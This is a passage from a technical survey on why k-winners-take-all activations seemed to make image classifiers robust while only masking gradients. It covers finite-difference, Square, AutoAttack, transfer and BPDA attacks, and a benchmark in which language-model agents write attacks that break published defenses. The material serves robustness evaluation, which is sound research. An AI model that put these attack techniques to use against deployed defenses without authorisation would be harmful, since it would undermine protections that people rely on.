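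*Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (2020) makes the operator smooth in a different way, by treating selection as a problem of moving mass from the values to two destinations, "selected" and "not selected". Sander and colleagues object that such operators are not sparse and can be slow to compute. They want sparsity partly because they apply their operator to a network that sends each input to a few specialized parts, where every nonzero gate means running another part. An attacker doesn't have this concern, and a dense operator could well be the better choice for an attack, because on the backward pass a gate of exactly zero with no slope passes no gradient to a unit that might become a winner after a slightly larger change.

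Sander and colleagues tested their operators on removing unneeded weights, fine-tuning image classifiers and routing inputs to specialized parts of a network. These tests show that gradients through a soft top-k are good enough for training. They don't show whether the operators would work for the exercise, because an attacker needs a gradient that stays accurate through all the k-WTA layers of a network that someone else trained with hard selection. Bakiskan and colleagues got mixed results with a cruder substitute, which weakened an attack in one setting, so there is reason for caution.

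The choice of $t$ would probably determine whether the attack succeeds. A very small $t$ leaves the substitute almost as jagged as k-WTA itself, while a very large one makes the gates nearly equal, so the gradient describes a network that hardly selects at all. A sensible starting point is the distance a layer's values typically move when the image changes by 8 levels, which an attacker can measure for each layer. Before using a substitute, the attacker can also check it with little computation by comparing its gradient with the finite-difference estimate on a few images. If the two directions mostly agree, the accumulated error the defenders describe is not a serious problem.

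### Transfer from a less sparse copy

The second exercise is to make adversarial examples on a network with a larger γ, whose output fluctuates less, and transfer them to the original network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this method to an earlier attack on stochastic activation pruning.

A white-box attacker can copy the target's weights and change only k, which requires no training. Xiao and colleagues' transfer tests didn't cover this case, because their source networks had independently trained weights. There is some reason to expect the copy to behave like the target. With ordinary training, Xiao and colleagues reached γ = 0.1 by lowering it gradually, so the final weights can't have moved far from weights that worked at a slightly larger γ.

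A small increase in γ doesn't smooth the network much. By the earlier estimate for normally distributed values, doubling γ from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks the typical jump by only about a third. At γ = 0.5, the units that swap have values near zero, so the jumps nearly vanish, as in a ReLU network. But each layer then passes on five times as many values as it did during training, and the copy may classify so poorly that its adversarial examples rarely fool the target.

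An attacker could try to avoid this trade-off by beginning with a large γ and lowering it in stages, starting each stage from the previous result. The early stages would find a rough direction on a smoother surface, and the later ones would correct it for the real network. The attacker could then use finite differences for only the last few steps, which would take a fraction of the two million evaluations.

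## Checking the result with other attacks

One team developed the attack that cut k-WTA's accuracy to 0.16%, and tested it only on ResNet-18 networks. A bug or a quirk of those networks could in principle produce such a result. Other groups have attacked k-WTA with quite different methods, and their results also suggest that it is not a robust defense.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a robustness test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. They tested it on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 points.

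Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which is PGD with a step size that adjusts automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising. It then continues from the best image it has found.

The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient can round to zero when a network is extremely confident. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which works with the logits, the raw class scores that the network later converts to probabilities:

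$$\text{DLR loss} = \frac{\text{closest rival's score} - \text{true class's score}}{\text{highest score} - \text{third-highest score}}$$

The loss is negative while the network classifies the input correctly and positive once it is wrong. If the scores are 9, 6 and 3, with the true class on top, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the network look far more confident but doesn't change the loss, so inflated scores can't flatten this gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, and on CIFAR-10 it tries all nine wrong classes.

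The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between two classes. Like DeepFool, it relies on a linear approximation of the network, so it also needs a useful gradient.

### Square Attack

The last attack uses no gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a random search that only needs the network's output scores. It tries to lower the correct class's lead,

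$$f_y(x') - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x'),$$

where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$, as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) sets out. The network is wrong as soon as the lead drops below zero. The search goes like this:

1. Pick a square patch at a random position in the image.
2. Push the pixel values inside it up or down, as far as the perturbation limit allows.
3. Run the network on the result. Keep the change if the lead has shrunk, and undo it if not.
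4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that Square Attack uses the full perturbation budget at every step, and that the square shape suits convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover about 80% of the image, and the search stops after 5,000 queries.

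The jumps in a k-WTA network do little to stop this search. Flipping a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other changes it by 16 levels, far more than the width of a plateau, so the two scores that the attack compares already include the effect of every jump in between. Some changes will shrink the lead only because the new image lands on a favorable plateau. The attack keeps those too, which does no harm to the search because an adversarial example only has to fool the network at one point.

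The search may also get stuck if it happens to land on an unusually low plateau that is still on the correct side of zero, because it then rejects any point that isn't lower. The natural remedy is to restart from scratch.

### AutoAttack's results on k-WTA

Croce and Hein attacked a k-WTA network that Xiao and colleagues had released. Here are the results next to those for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which uses an ordinary activation function:

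| Attack | k-WTA | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 79.28% | 87.14% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| APGD, DLR | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| All four together | 18.50% | 44.04% |
| Originally reported | 52.4% | 47.04% |

On the ordinary network, the three gradient attacks agreed to within half a percentage point. Square Attack was much weaker, as expected, because following a good gradient should be more efficient than guessing. On the k-WTA network, Square Attack was the strongest. It broke 5,884 of the 7,928 test images that the network had classified correctly, while the best gradient attack broke 4,694. The three gradient attacks together added only 194 images to Square Attack's total.

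A black-box attack that beats the white-box ones is a classic sign of gradient masking. The published transfer tests did not show this sign, but a stronger black-box attack shows it clearly.

The size of the gap matters because Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks in the same study, though never by more than 6 points. Of the 31 CIFAR-10 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested under a per-pixel limit, the k-WTA network is the only one on which Square Attack was the strongest, and it led by 12 points.

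FAB did even worse. It didn't break a single image, so on its own it would have made the network look perfectly robust. Croce and Hein had found that FAB usually copes well with gradient masking, and they don't explain the exception. It probably failed in part because the slope of a single plateau is useless for estimating where the class boundary lies. FAB also tends to return images that sit almost exactly on the boundary, where a tiny shift could easily bring back the right answer on a k-WTA network.

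Against k-WTA, a single run of APGD with cross-entropy left 39.99% accuracy, and five runs left 32.38%. The same repetition lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on the network of Mądry and colleagues. The unusually large drop for k-WTA suggests that individual runs were succeeding partly by chance.

Croce and Hein also ran plain PGD with a step size of a tenth of the perturbation limit, almost exactly what Xiao and colleagues had used. With 100 steps instead of 40, and five runs instead of one, it reduced accuracy to 36.32%. So about 16 of the 52.4 points seem to have come from stopping the attack too early and running it only once. The best fixed step size for plain PGD was twice the limit, which reduced accuracy to 34.19%. Steps that large work worse on most other networks, and Croce and Hein describe PGD with such steps as closer to an informed random search than to following a gradient.

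### Why 18.50% and 0.16% are not comparable

The two figures are for different networks. An appendix to the AutoAttack paper identifies the k-WTA network as a DenseNet-121, whereas Tramèr and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18. The reported accuracy of 52.4% matches the figure that Xiao and colleagues gave for their adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with γ = 0.1. But the clean accuracy is 79.28%, compared with 81.6% in their paper, so the released network may not be exactly the one they tested.

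Square Attack also had a much smaller budget of 5,000 queries per image, while the finite-difference attack used up to two million evaluations. When Croce and Hein allowed Square Attack 10,000 queries and 10 restarts in the same appendix, accuracy fell to 8.0%. They used only 500 images for this run, so the sampling error is a little over one percentage point, much too small to account for the drop.

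The 18.50% therefore reflects the point at which the attack's fixed budget ran out, and doesn't show that DenseNet-121 is more robust than ResNet-18. An attack with two million evaluations might well bring that figure close to zero too. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. Even without being adapted to k-WTA, it was enough to show that a claim about the defense was off by more than 30 points.

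### Copying the network's answers

Square Attack and the finite-difference attack both need the network's scores. *Beware the Black-Box* tested what an attacker can do with only the final labels and some training data. The study covers nine defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale pictures of clothing. It leaves out adversarial training to measure what each defense contributes by itself.

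The attacker takes some of the original training images, replaces their labels with the defended network's predictions, and trains a small substitute network with ReLU activations on them. The attacker then creates new images by moving each existing one a tenth of the pixel range in the direction of the substitute's gradient, labels them the same way, and retrains the substitute. After four rounds, the substitute should imitate the defended network fairly closely. The attacker runs ordinary gradient attacks on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the defended network.

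A substitute network is particularly well suited to attacking k-WTA. It learns to reproduce the k-WTA network's answers, but because it uses ReLU, it doesn't have k-WTA's jumps and its gradients stay usable.

The study gives each defense's accuracy relative to an undefended network. The table converts these differences back into accuracies for CIFAR-10, using the momentum attack MIM, the most effective attack against the undefended network:

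| What the attacker has | Undefended | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| All training data with its true labels, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
| 1% of the training data, plus queries | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25%, plus queries | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50%, plus queries | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75%, plus queries | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100%, plus queries | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Against attacks without queries, k-WTA made no difference. Against attacks that used queries and at least a quarter of the training data, the k-WTA network did considerably worse than the undefended network. *Beware the Black-Box* describes its results on both datasets as roughly the same as the undefended network or slightly worse, which understates gaps of 12 to 26 points.

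The study attributes the slightly worse performance to lower clean accuracy. Its k-WTA network classified about 87.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.8% for the undefended network. The study attributes this gap to the use of different software libraries, PyTorch for the k-WTA network and Keras for the undefended one, and not necessarily to k-WTA.

Clean accuracy probably isn't the explanation, though. In the tests with queries and all the training data, the k-WTA network kept 95.7% accuracy under the weak C&W attack, which is higher than its accuracy on clean images, so most of the test images must have been ones it already classified correctly. The different software is still a problem because networks trained with different code can differ in how easy they are to imitate, and the comparison can't separate this from the effect of the activation function.

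The Fashion-MNIST results are easier to interpret because the two networks' clean accuracies were only half a point apart. An attacker with queries and all the training data reduced accuracy to 11.1% on the undefended network and 6.3% on the k-WTA network. When the attacker had 1% of the data, the k-WTA network was more accurate, at 52.4% compared with 47.5%. These results count heavily against the idea that k-WTA protects a network from black-box attackers, which was part of the reason the study included k-WTA, but they don't establish that it makes a network easier to attack.

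According to the study, black-box attackers see only the network's answers, so a new activation function that leaves nearly all the answers on clean images unchanged does little to stop them. It would help only if it fundamentally changed how the network processes an image, and the study found no sign that k-WTA does this.

### Searching for an attack automatically

With all of these methods, a person still has to choose the attack. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried to have a program choose it instead. The program selects from components of the attacks that experts had built against earlier defenses. These components are eight basic attacks with adjustable settings, a range of loss functions, and ways to simplify the network, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA to it.

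The program first uses APGD to test which simplification helps most. It then draws 64 candidate attacks and runs them on 100 images, discarding any that exceed a time limit. The best quarter go on to a second round with twice as many images, and so on until one attack remains. Finally, the program sets aside the images that this attack breaks and searches for a second attack, and then a third, to break the rest.

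k-WTA accounts for four of the results on CIFAR-10. All times are for a single graphics card:

| Training | Perturbation limit | AutoAttack | Automated search | Time to run the attack | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% | 22 min | 189 min |
| Adversarial | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% | 100 min | 179 min |
| Same network, 30 seconds allowed per image | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% | 2,280 min | 1,548 min |
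| Adversarial | 8/255 | 5.40% | 2.31% | 146 min | 828 min |

The last row comes closest to a direct comparison with the hand-built attack, because Yao and colleagues quote the 0.16% figure for this network. They describe that attack as NES (natural evolution strategies), which estimates gradients from function values alone. To test whether their program could find an alternative, they removed NES from its options before starting the search. The search still reached 2.31%, which they credit to a better choice of loss function and not to any of the network simplifications.

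The text and the printed formula in the paper by Tramèr and colleagues don't match. The label NES is consistent with the view that they used finite differences. *Beware the Black-Box* instead treats the attack as a white-box method that averages gradients, as the formula does.

The same row helps to explain the distance between 18.50% and 0.16%. AutoAttack left 18.50% on the DenseNet-121 but only 5.40% here, so the choice of network probably accounts for a good part of it. (This is a rough guide, because Yao and colleagues don't list the network among those they got from a defense's authors and may have trained their own copy.)

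The two middle rows show that automated tests can overestimate robustness even when their results are similar. With the normal time limit, AutoAttack and the automated search both measured about 64% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained network at the smaller perturbation limit. When Yao and colleagues raised the search's time limit to 30 seconds per image, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%, so both earlier estimates were more than 45 points too high.

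The extra time probably allowed the search to use NES. The version in the menu uses 320,000 evaluations per image at its largest settings, which would take 16 seconds on a card that handles 20,000 images per second (the speed assumed earlier for the hand-built attack). The attack the program found took about 14 seconds per image. If it did use NES, the search rediscovered a smaller version of the hand-built attack.

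For comparison, Yao and colleagues ran the search on five leading networks that use improved forms of adversarial training. Each result differed from AutoAttack's by less than 0.1 points. AutoAttack's figures seem reliable for networks with useful gradients, but much less so for k-WTA.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues' key message was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to each defense. They broke thirteen defenses, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

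The results of the automated search partly contradict this. Yao and colleagues compared the search with three hand-built attacks that it could not select. Against k-WTA, it came within about 2 percentage points of the expert result. Against another defense, it left 3.07% accuracy, while the experts had left none. The third defense rejects suspicious inputs. There, the search left 26.87% accuracy once it could chain eight attacks instead of three, compared with 31.6% for the attack by the defense's own creators.

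But people had supplied every option the search could choose from. Yao and colleagues accept that these options will always be incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. For BPDA, for example, the search could choose only between passing the gradient straight through, a single convolution, and a small two-layer network. None of these is a smooth version of top-k, so the search couldn't have tried the approach that Tramèr and colleagues left as an exercise. A person also had to suspect that 63.56% was too high and give the program more time.

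AI agents aren't limited to a fixed set of attacks, because a language model can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works in *AutoAdvExBench*. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had ruled out automation in a 2020 paper they co-wrote. Their agent broke 75% of a set of defenses written as homework-style exercises, but only 13% of real defenses. A stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defenses (21%), so success on the exercises was evidently a poor guide to success on research code.

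Even a 13% success rate is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "cannot be automated". The claim is more plausible if it refers only to fixed procedures. A defense may still need an attack tailored to it, but a program can now do some of the tailoring. The benchmark results date from March 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at programming and finding security flaws, so current success rates are probably considerably higher.

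Such agents still have plenty of defenses to test. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them. According to the paper, adversarial training still holds up in practice, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other threat models. k-WTA would no longer be a good test of an agent's skill, because a working attack has been public since 2020 and the agent could look it up.

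## Telling a real gain from a false one when the activation is changed

The later attacks show that k-WTA networks are far less robust than Xiao and colleagues reported, but they don't show whether k-WTA helped, hurt or made no difference compared with ReLU. To find out, a tester has to take two networks that differ only in their activation function and attack each one with whatever works best against it.

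### Why the same attacks can give an unfair comparison

Running the same attacks on both networks sounds fairer, and it is what Xiao and colleagues did. But an attack can suit one network much better than the other. Let $R$ be a network's true robust accuracy, and $e$ the share of images that an attack fails to break even though an adversarial example exists. The attack then measures $R + e$, and the measured gain from k-WTA is

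$$(R_{\text{k-WTA}} + e_{\text{k-WTA}}) - (R_{\text{ReLU}} + e_{\text{ReLU}}) = (R_{\text{k-WTA}} - R_{\text{ReLU}}) + (e_{\text{k-WTA}} - e_{\text{ReLU}}).$$

The first bracket on the right is the real gain. The second is the difference in how often the attack fails, and gradient masking makes it large.

Xiao and colleagues matched the networks and their training well, so the error was in the second bracket. This table sets their figures for γ = 0.1 beside the lowest accuracy that later attacks reached:

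| Network | Training | ReLU, original attacks | k-WTA, original attacks | k-WTA, later attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |
| DenseNet-121 | Adversarial | 46.3% | 52.4% | 7.40% |

On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the measured gain was 7.1 points. The finite-difference attack shows that $e_{\text{k-WTA}}$ had been at least 50 points.

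A better attack would probably lower the ReLU network's 43.6% too, but k-WTA would match it only if that figure also fell to 0.16%, which is very unlikely. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defenses with AutoAttack, lists a similar network, a PreActResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 83.34%, almost the same as the ReLU network's 83.5%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 43.21%.

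k-WTA probably lowered the adversarially trained ResNet-18's robust accuracy by around 40 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse. With ordinary training, there was no robustness to lose, and k-WTA lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

### Why adversarial training stopped working

Adversarial training can only fix weaknesses that its own attack finds. On a k-WTA network, even 400 steps of PGD made no reliable progress, so the 8 steps used in training were unlikely to find the adversarial examples the network needed to train on.

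The training did include some adversarial examples, because PGD often finds them on a k-WTA network by chance. It also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points, similar to the 9.4-point drop for ReLU. Training on random noise would probably have lowered it less. The network most likely learned to resist the kind of example that a short PGD run finds by chance, which raised its accuracy under PGD from 13.3% to 51.4%. Its training rarely included the examples found by following the broader trend in the loss, as the finite-difference attack does.

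Weight updates may add to the problem because they move the jumps as well as the trend. An image that fooled the network because it lay on an unlucky plateau can stop fooling it after the next update, although the trend has hardly changed. The training loss would then fall without much gain in robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues link three of their thirteen defenses to weak training attacks of this kind, a problem already seen with thermometer encoding.

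The obvious repair is to train against the finite-difference attack, but this would take a lot of computation. With 50,000 images, 80 epochs, 8 steps and 20,000 evaluations per step, training would need 640 billion evaluations, which would take about a year on one GPU at the 20,000 images per second assumed earlier. A defender could use fewer samples per step, but the training examples would be weaker. Neither team reported trying this kind of training.

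Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the networks with ordinary training and standard adversarial training. They left out the two trained with TRADES and free adversarial training, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 55.0% and 49.1% accuracy under attack. Those figures are unsupported because they come from the same weak attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues haven't refuted them with the hand-built attack.

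Free adversarial training seems likely to fail in the same way, because its frequent weight updates move the jumps before each new step of the training attack. TRADES is harder to predict, because it also relies on a gradient to find its perturbed copies, but its penalty could in principle shrink the jumps.

### An attack on the wrong version of a defense

Stochastic activation pruning is an earlier change to the activations, and the 2018 study had apparently settled its case by cutting its accuracy to 0%. The proposal, *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), adds random pruning to a network that is already trained. In a layer with values $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the defense makes $r$ random draws, and each draw picks unit $j$ with probability

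$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_i |h_i|}.$$

The defense keeps a unit if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability $q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$. It divides each kept unit by its $q_j$ and sets the others to zero.

In the four-unit layer from the earlier example, with values (3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50), four draws give survival probabilities of about 0.87, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.24. The last unit is usually zero, but when it survives, its value becomes 0.50/0.24, or about 2.1. Dividing by the survival probability keeps each unit's average equal to its original value.

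Dhillon and Carlini (2020) describe a flaw in the 2018 attack in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The defense is supposed to average its output over many random passes, but Athalye and colleagues left this step out of their re-implementation. A single pass is noisier, so they had to double the number of draws to get clean accuracy back to about 83%. With more draws, fewer units were pruned, which weakened the defense. Dhillon had co-written the defense and Carlini the attack, and Carlini took sole responsibility for the error.

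The original attack mostly failed against the correct version, which averages 100 passes. It produced a chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then looked for other signs of masking and found that a transfer attack beat the white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network succeeded against the defended one 70% of the time.

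This suggested using the undefended network's gradient directly. The repaired attack runs the defended network on the forward pass and omits the pruning on the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The substitute works well here because pruning leaves each unit's average value unchanged and the original network worked without it. A k-WTA network has no such original, because it was trained with k-WTA in place, and its weights may classify badly without it. Dhillon and Carlini also warn that BPDA often weakens an attack unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

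The conclusion still held, but for two years it rested on an attack that didn't work against the actual defense. Dhillon and Carlini say that the need for an unusual setting should have alerted people to the error, and that they found it only because both teams had released their code. The 0.16% result for k-WTA can't have this fault, because Tramèr and colleagues attacked the networks that Xiao and colleagues had released.

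### Smoother activations

If jumps spoil the gradients that adversarial training needs, a smoother activation function might improve them. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested this idea. ReLU has no jumps in its value, but its slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero. One smooth alternative is Parametric Softplus,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}.$$

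With α = 10, its slope rises from 0.27 at −0.1 to 0.73 at 0.1.

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a one-step training attack and a limit of 4 pixel levels. They measured robust accuracy with 200 steps of PGD. In their most informative experiment, every network used ReLU on the forward pass, and only the slopes on the backward pass during training changed:

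| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Generating adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks, so the usual objection to a new activation function, that it masks gradients from the attacker, doesn't apply. The 3.9-point gain must come from the trained weights, which could still mask gradients.

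Using smooth functions on the forward pass as well brought larger gains. Parametric Softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy, and SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by its sigmoid, reached 42.3% with clean accuracy of 69.7%. More computation did not bring ReLU up to these levels. Training against a two-step attack added 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

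Another experiment varied the size of the break in the activation function's slope. ELU has a slope of α just below zero and 1 above it, so it is smooth only at α = 1. Robust accuracy fell steadily from 41.1% at α = 1 to 33.2% at α = 2. With a version of ELU that stays smooth for every α, it fell by at most 0.5 points over the same range. If a break in the slope can lower robust accuracy by about 8 points, it is less surprising that k-WTA, whose output itself jumps, did so much more damage.

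Xie and colleagues also ran several tests for gradient masking on the SiLU network. Its accuracy leveled off as PGD ran for more steps, falling from 48.7% at 5 steps to 42.7% at 50 and 42.3% at 200. Doubling the perturbation limit cut accuracy by more than 25 points, and a limit of 16 levels brought it to zero. The loss surface was smoother than with ReLU. A k-WTA network would fail the step-count and loss-surface tests. All of the tests depend on PGD or the loss surface, so a black-box attack would have been a useful addition.

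The gains are less consistent on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, Softplus improved a ResNet-18 by 2.3 points and GELU, another smooth function, by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did clearly worse than ReLU. Their error on the training images was also higher, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU, so the problem seems to be in the training. Xie and colleagues note that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings.

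*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that SiLU helped on CIFAR-10, by 0.8 points with the standard training images and 1.13 with additional ones. Other smooth functions were not reliably better than ReLU, which the paper still calls a good choice. Smoothing the activation seems to bring a real gain in some settings, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is small.

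### RobustBench as a yardstick

A gain of one point is only meaningful if the attacks are reliable to within a point. RobustBench tries to ensure this by restricting which defenses it accepts. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, a network must meet three conditions:

- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** Otherwise, testers need gradient-free attacks, which tend to be weaker, or a substitute built for that defense.
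- **Its output is not random.** Averaging over the randomness may not be enough to attack it, and even the definition of robust accuracy changes if the same image can get different labels.
- **It does not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image.** Computing gradients through such a process is very difficult or very expensive.

k-WTA meets all three, since its gradients are misleading but not zero. A further check exposes it. RobustBench marks a result as possibly unreliable if a black-box attack does better than the white-box ones, and Croce and colleagues use k-WTA as their example. They restarted Square Attack 30 times, and accuracy on the DenseNet-121 fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

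In April 2026, that network ranked 94th of 99 on the CIFAR-10 list for the usual limit of 8 levels. The top network had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. It is a very large Wide ResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

The ranking by itself says little about activation functions, because the networks also differ in size, training method and data. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, allows a cleaner comparison. It takes a network that has already had adversarial training and adds an operation after the activations that removes small variations around each feature's mean. RobustBench lists two such networks along with the originals:

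| Original network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 and 1.0 points of robust accuracy to two networks, and the first gain would have set a new record. When the attackers used a smooth substitute for the added operation on the backward pass, both networks scored slightly below the originals. The same pattern appeared with k-WTA, but on a much larger scale. Here AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by only 2 to 3 points, which was enough to make a small loss look like a gain.

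### Random winners

The boldest claim for a winner-take-all activation is still standing. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, combine competition with randomness. In their version of LWTA, the network draws each group's winner at random, and units with larger values have a better chance. The probabilities for a group with values $h_1, \dots, h_U$ are

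$$p_u = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}}.$$

Panousis, Chatzis and other colleagues had also combined the idea with a way of learning which parts of each layer the network needs, in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021).

The results below are for adversarially trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 levels. The last column uses a version of APGD that averages 20 gradients at each step:

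| Width | ReLU, PGD | Random LWTA, clean | Random LWTA, PGD | Random LWTA, AutoAttack | Random LWTA, averaged APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.24% | 87.00% | 81.87% | 74.71% | 76.15% |
| 5 | 54.36% | 91.88% | 83.4% | 81.22% | 77.65% |
| 10 | 55.78% | 92.26% | 84.3% | 82.60% | 79.00% |

If these figures were right, a network from 2021 would beat the best network on RobustBench by almost 9 points without any additional images, and even the narrowest version would score higher. RobustBench doesn't accept random networks, so none of them is on the list.

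There are good reasons to doubt the claimed improvement. The clean accuracy is high, and on RobustBench, every network with at least 90% clean accuracy and no additional training images scores below 37% under AutoAttack. A network that loses so little clean accuracy in adversarial training may have been trained on weak adversarial examples. Also, Xiao and colleagues' own LWTA networks, which always chose the largest value, gained only 3 to 4 points over ReLU with adversarial training. The random draw therefore seems to account for most of the claimed improvement, and randomness is well known to weaken gradient attacks.

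Panousis and colleagues tried to account for the randomness, and took the small drop in accuracy under the averaged attack as support for their claim. But averaging gradients may not work here, however many draws the attacker uses. The input affects both a unit's value and its chance of winning, and a backward pass that treats the winners as fixed misses the effect on the chance of winning.

Consider a group of two units, both with value 2, that feed one output through weights of 1 and 3. Each unit wins half the time. The average output is $p_1 h_1 + 3p_2 h_2$, and its true slope with respect to the first unit is

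$$p_1 + p_1 p_2\,(h_1 - 3h_2) = 0.5 + 0.25 \times (2 - 6) = -0.5.$$

Raising the first unit lowers the average output, because that unit then wins more often and contributes less than the other unit. Holding the winners fixed gives a slope of 1 when the first unit wins and 0 when it loses, so the average slope is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. Panousis and colleagues trained with a smooth version of the draw, which would include the change in how often each unit wins, but they don't specify whether the attacks used it too.

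They also classify each image with a single random draw, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it is misclassified. Tramèr and colleagues found this weakness in another randomized defense, which misclassified even unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5% per attempt, an attacker would have a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

*Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) repeats the results but presents the method as its own, so it is not an independent test. No independent attack that averages over the randomness seems to have been published. The finite-difference attack would be a natural choice because it would account for how the input changes the winners, and averaging over many queries would handle the random draws. Until someone runs such a test, the 82.60% is best treated as unconfirmed.

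### Sparse and spiking networks since 2025

Much of the recent work on sparse activity and robustness concerns spiking networks. Each unit imitates a biological neuron by building up a potential over time and sending a pulse when the potential crosses a threshold. The pulse is all or nothing, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore train these networks by replacing the derivative with a smooth approximation, called a surrogate gradient. This is in effect BPDA, and an attacker can use it too.

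*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attackers often reuse the surrogate from training, which can make an attack ineffective and the network look robust. It instead runs PGD and both versions of APGD with a range of surrogates on each image until one succeeds, and it also runs Square Attack. Of the recent papers discussed here, its tests are the closest to those that exposed k-WTA.

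*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) finds gradient masking in networks whose layers learn separately, without backpropagation through the whole network. Attacks using gradients from the same local method were weak. The paper therefore takes gradients from a second model, which uses backpropagation with surrogates, and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. It argues that this masking falls outside the usual categories because it comes from how the attacker computes the gradient.

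Other papers treat sparse gradients as a source of robustness. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that one type of spiking network, with no defense added, resists attacks about as well as several leading defenses. It cites a theoretical result that networks with more nonzero entries in their gradients are more vulnerable to attacks relative to random noise. It also checks the size of the gradients to rule out gradient masking.

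Checking for nonzero gradients is too weak on its own, since k-WTA networks have them too. The theoretical argument has a similar gap, because a gradient with few nonzero entries limits the damage from a small input change only if the gradient stays accurate throughout that change.

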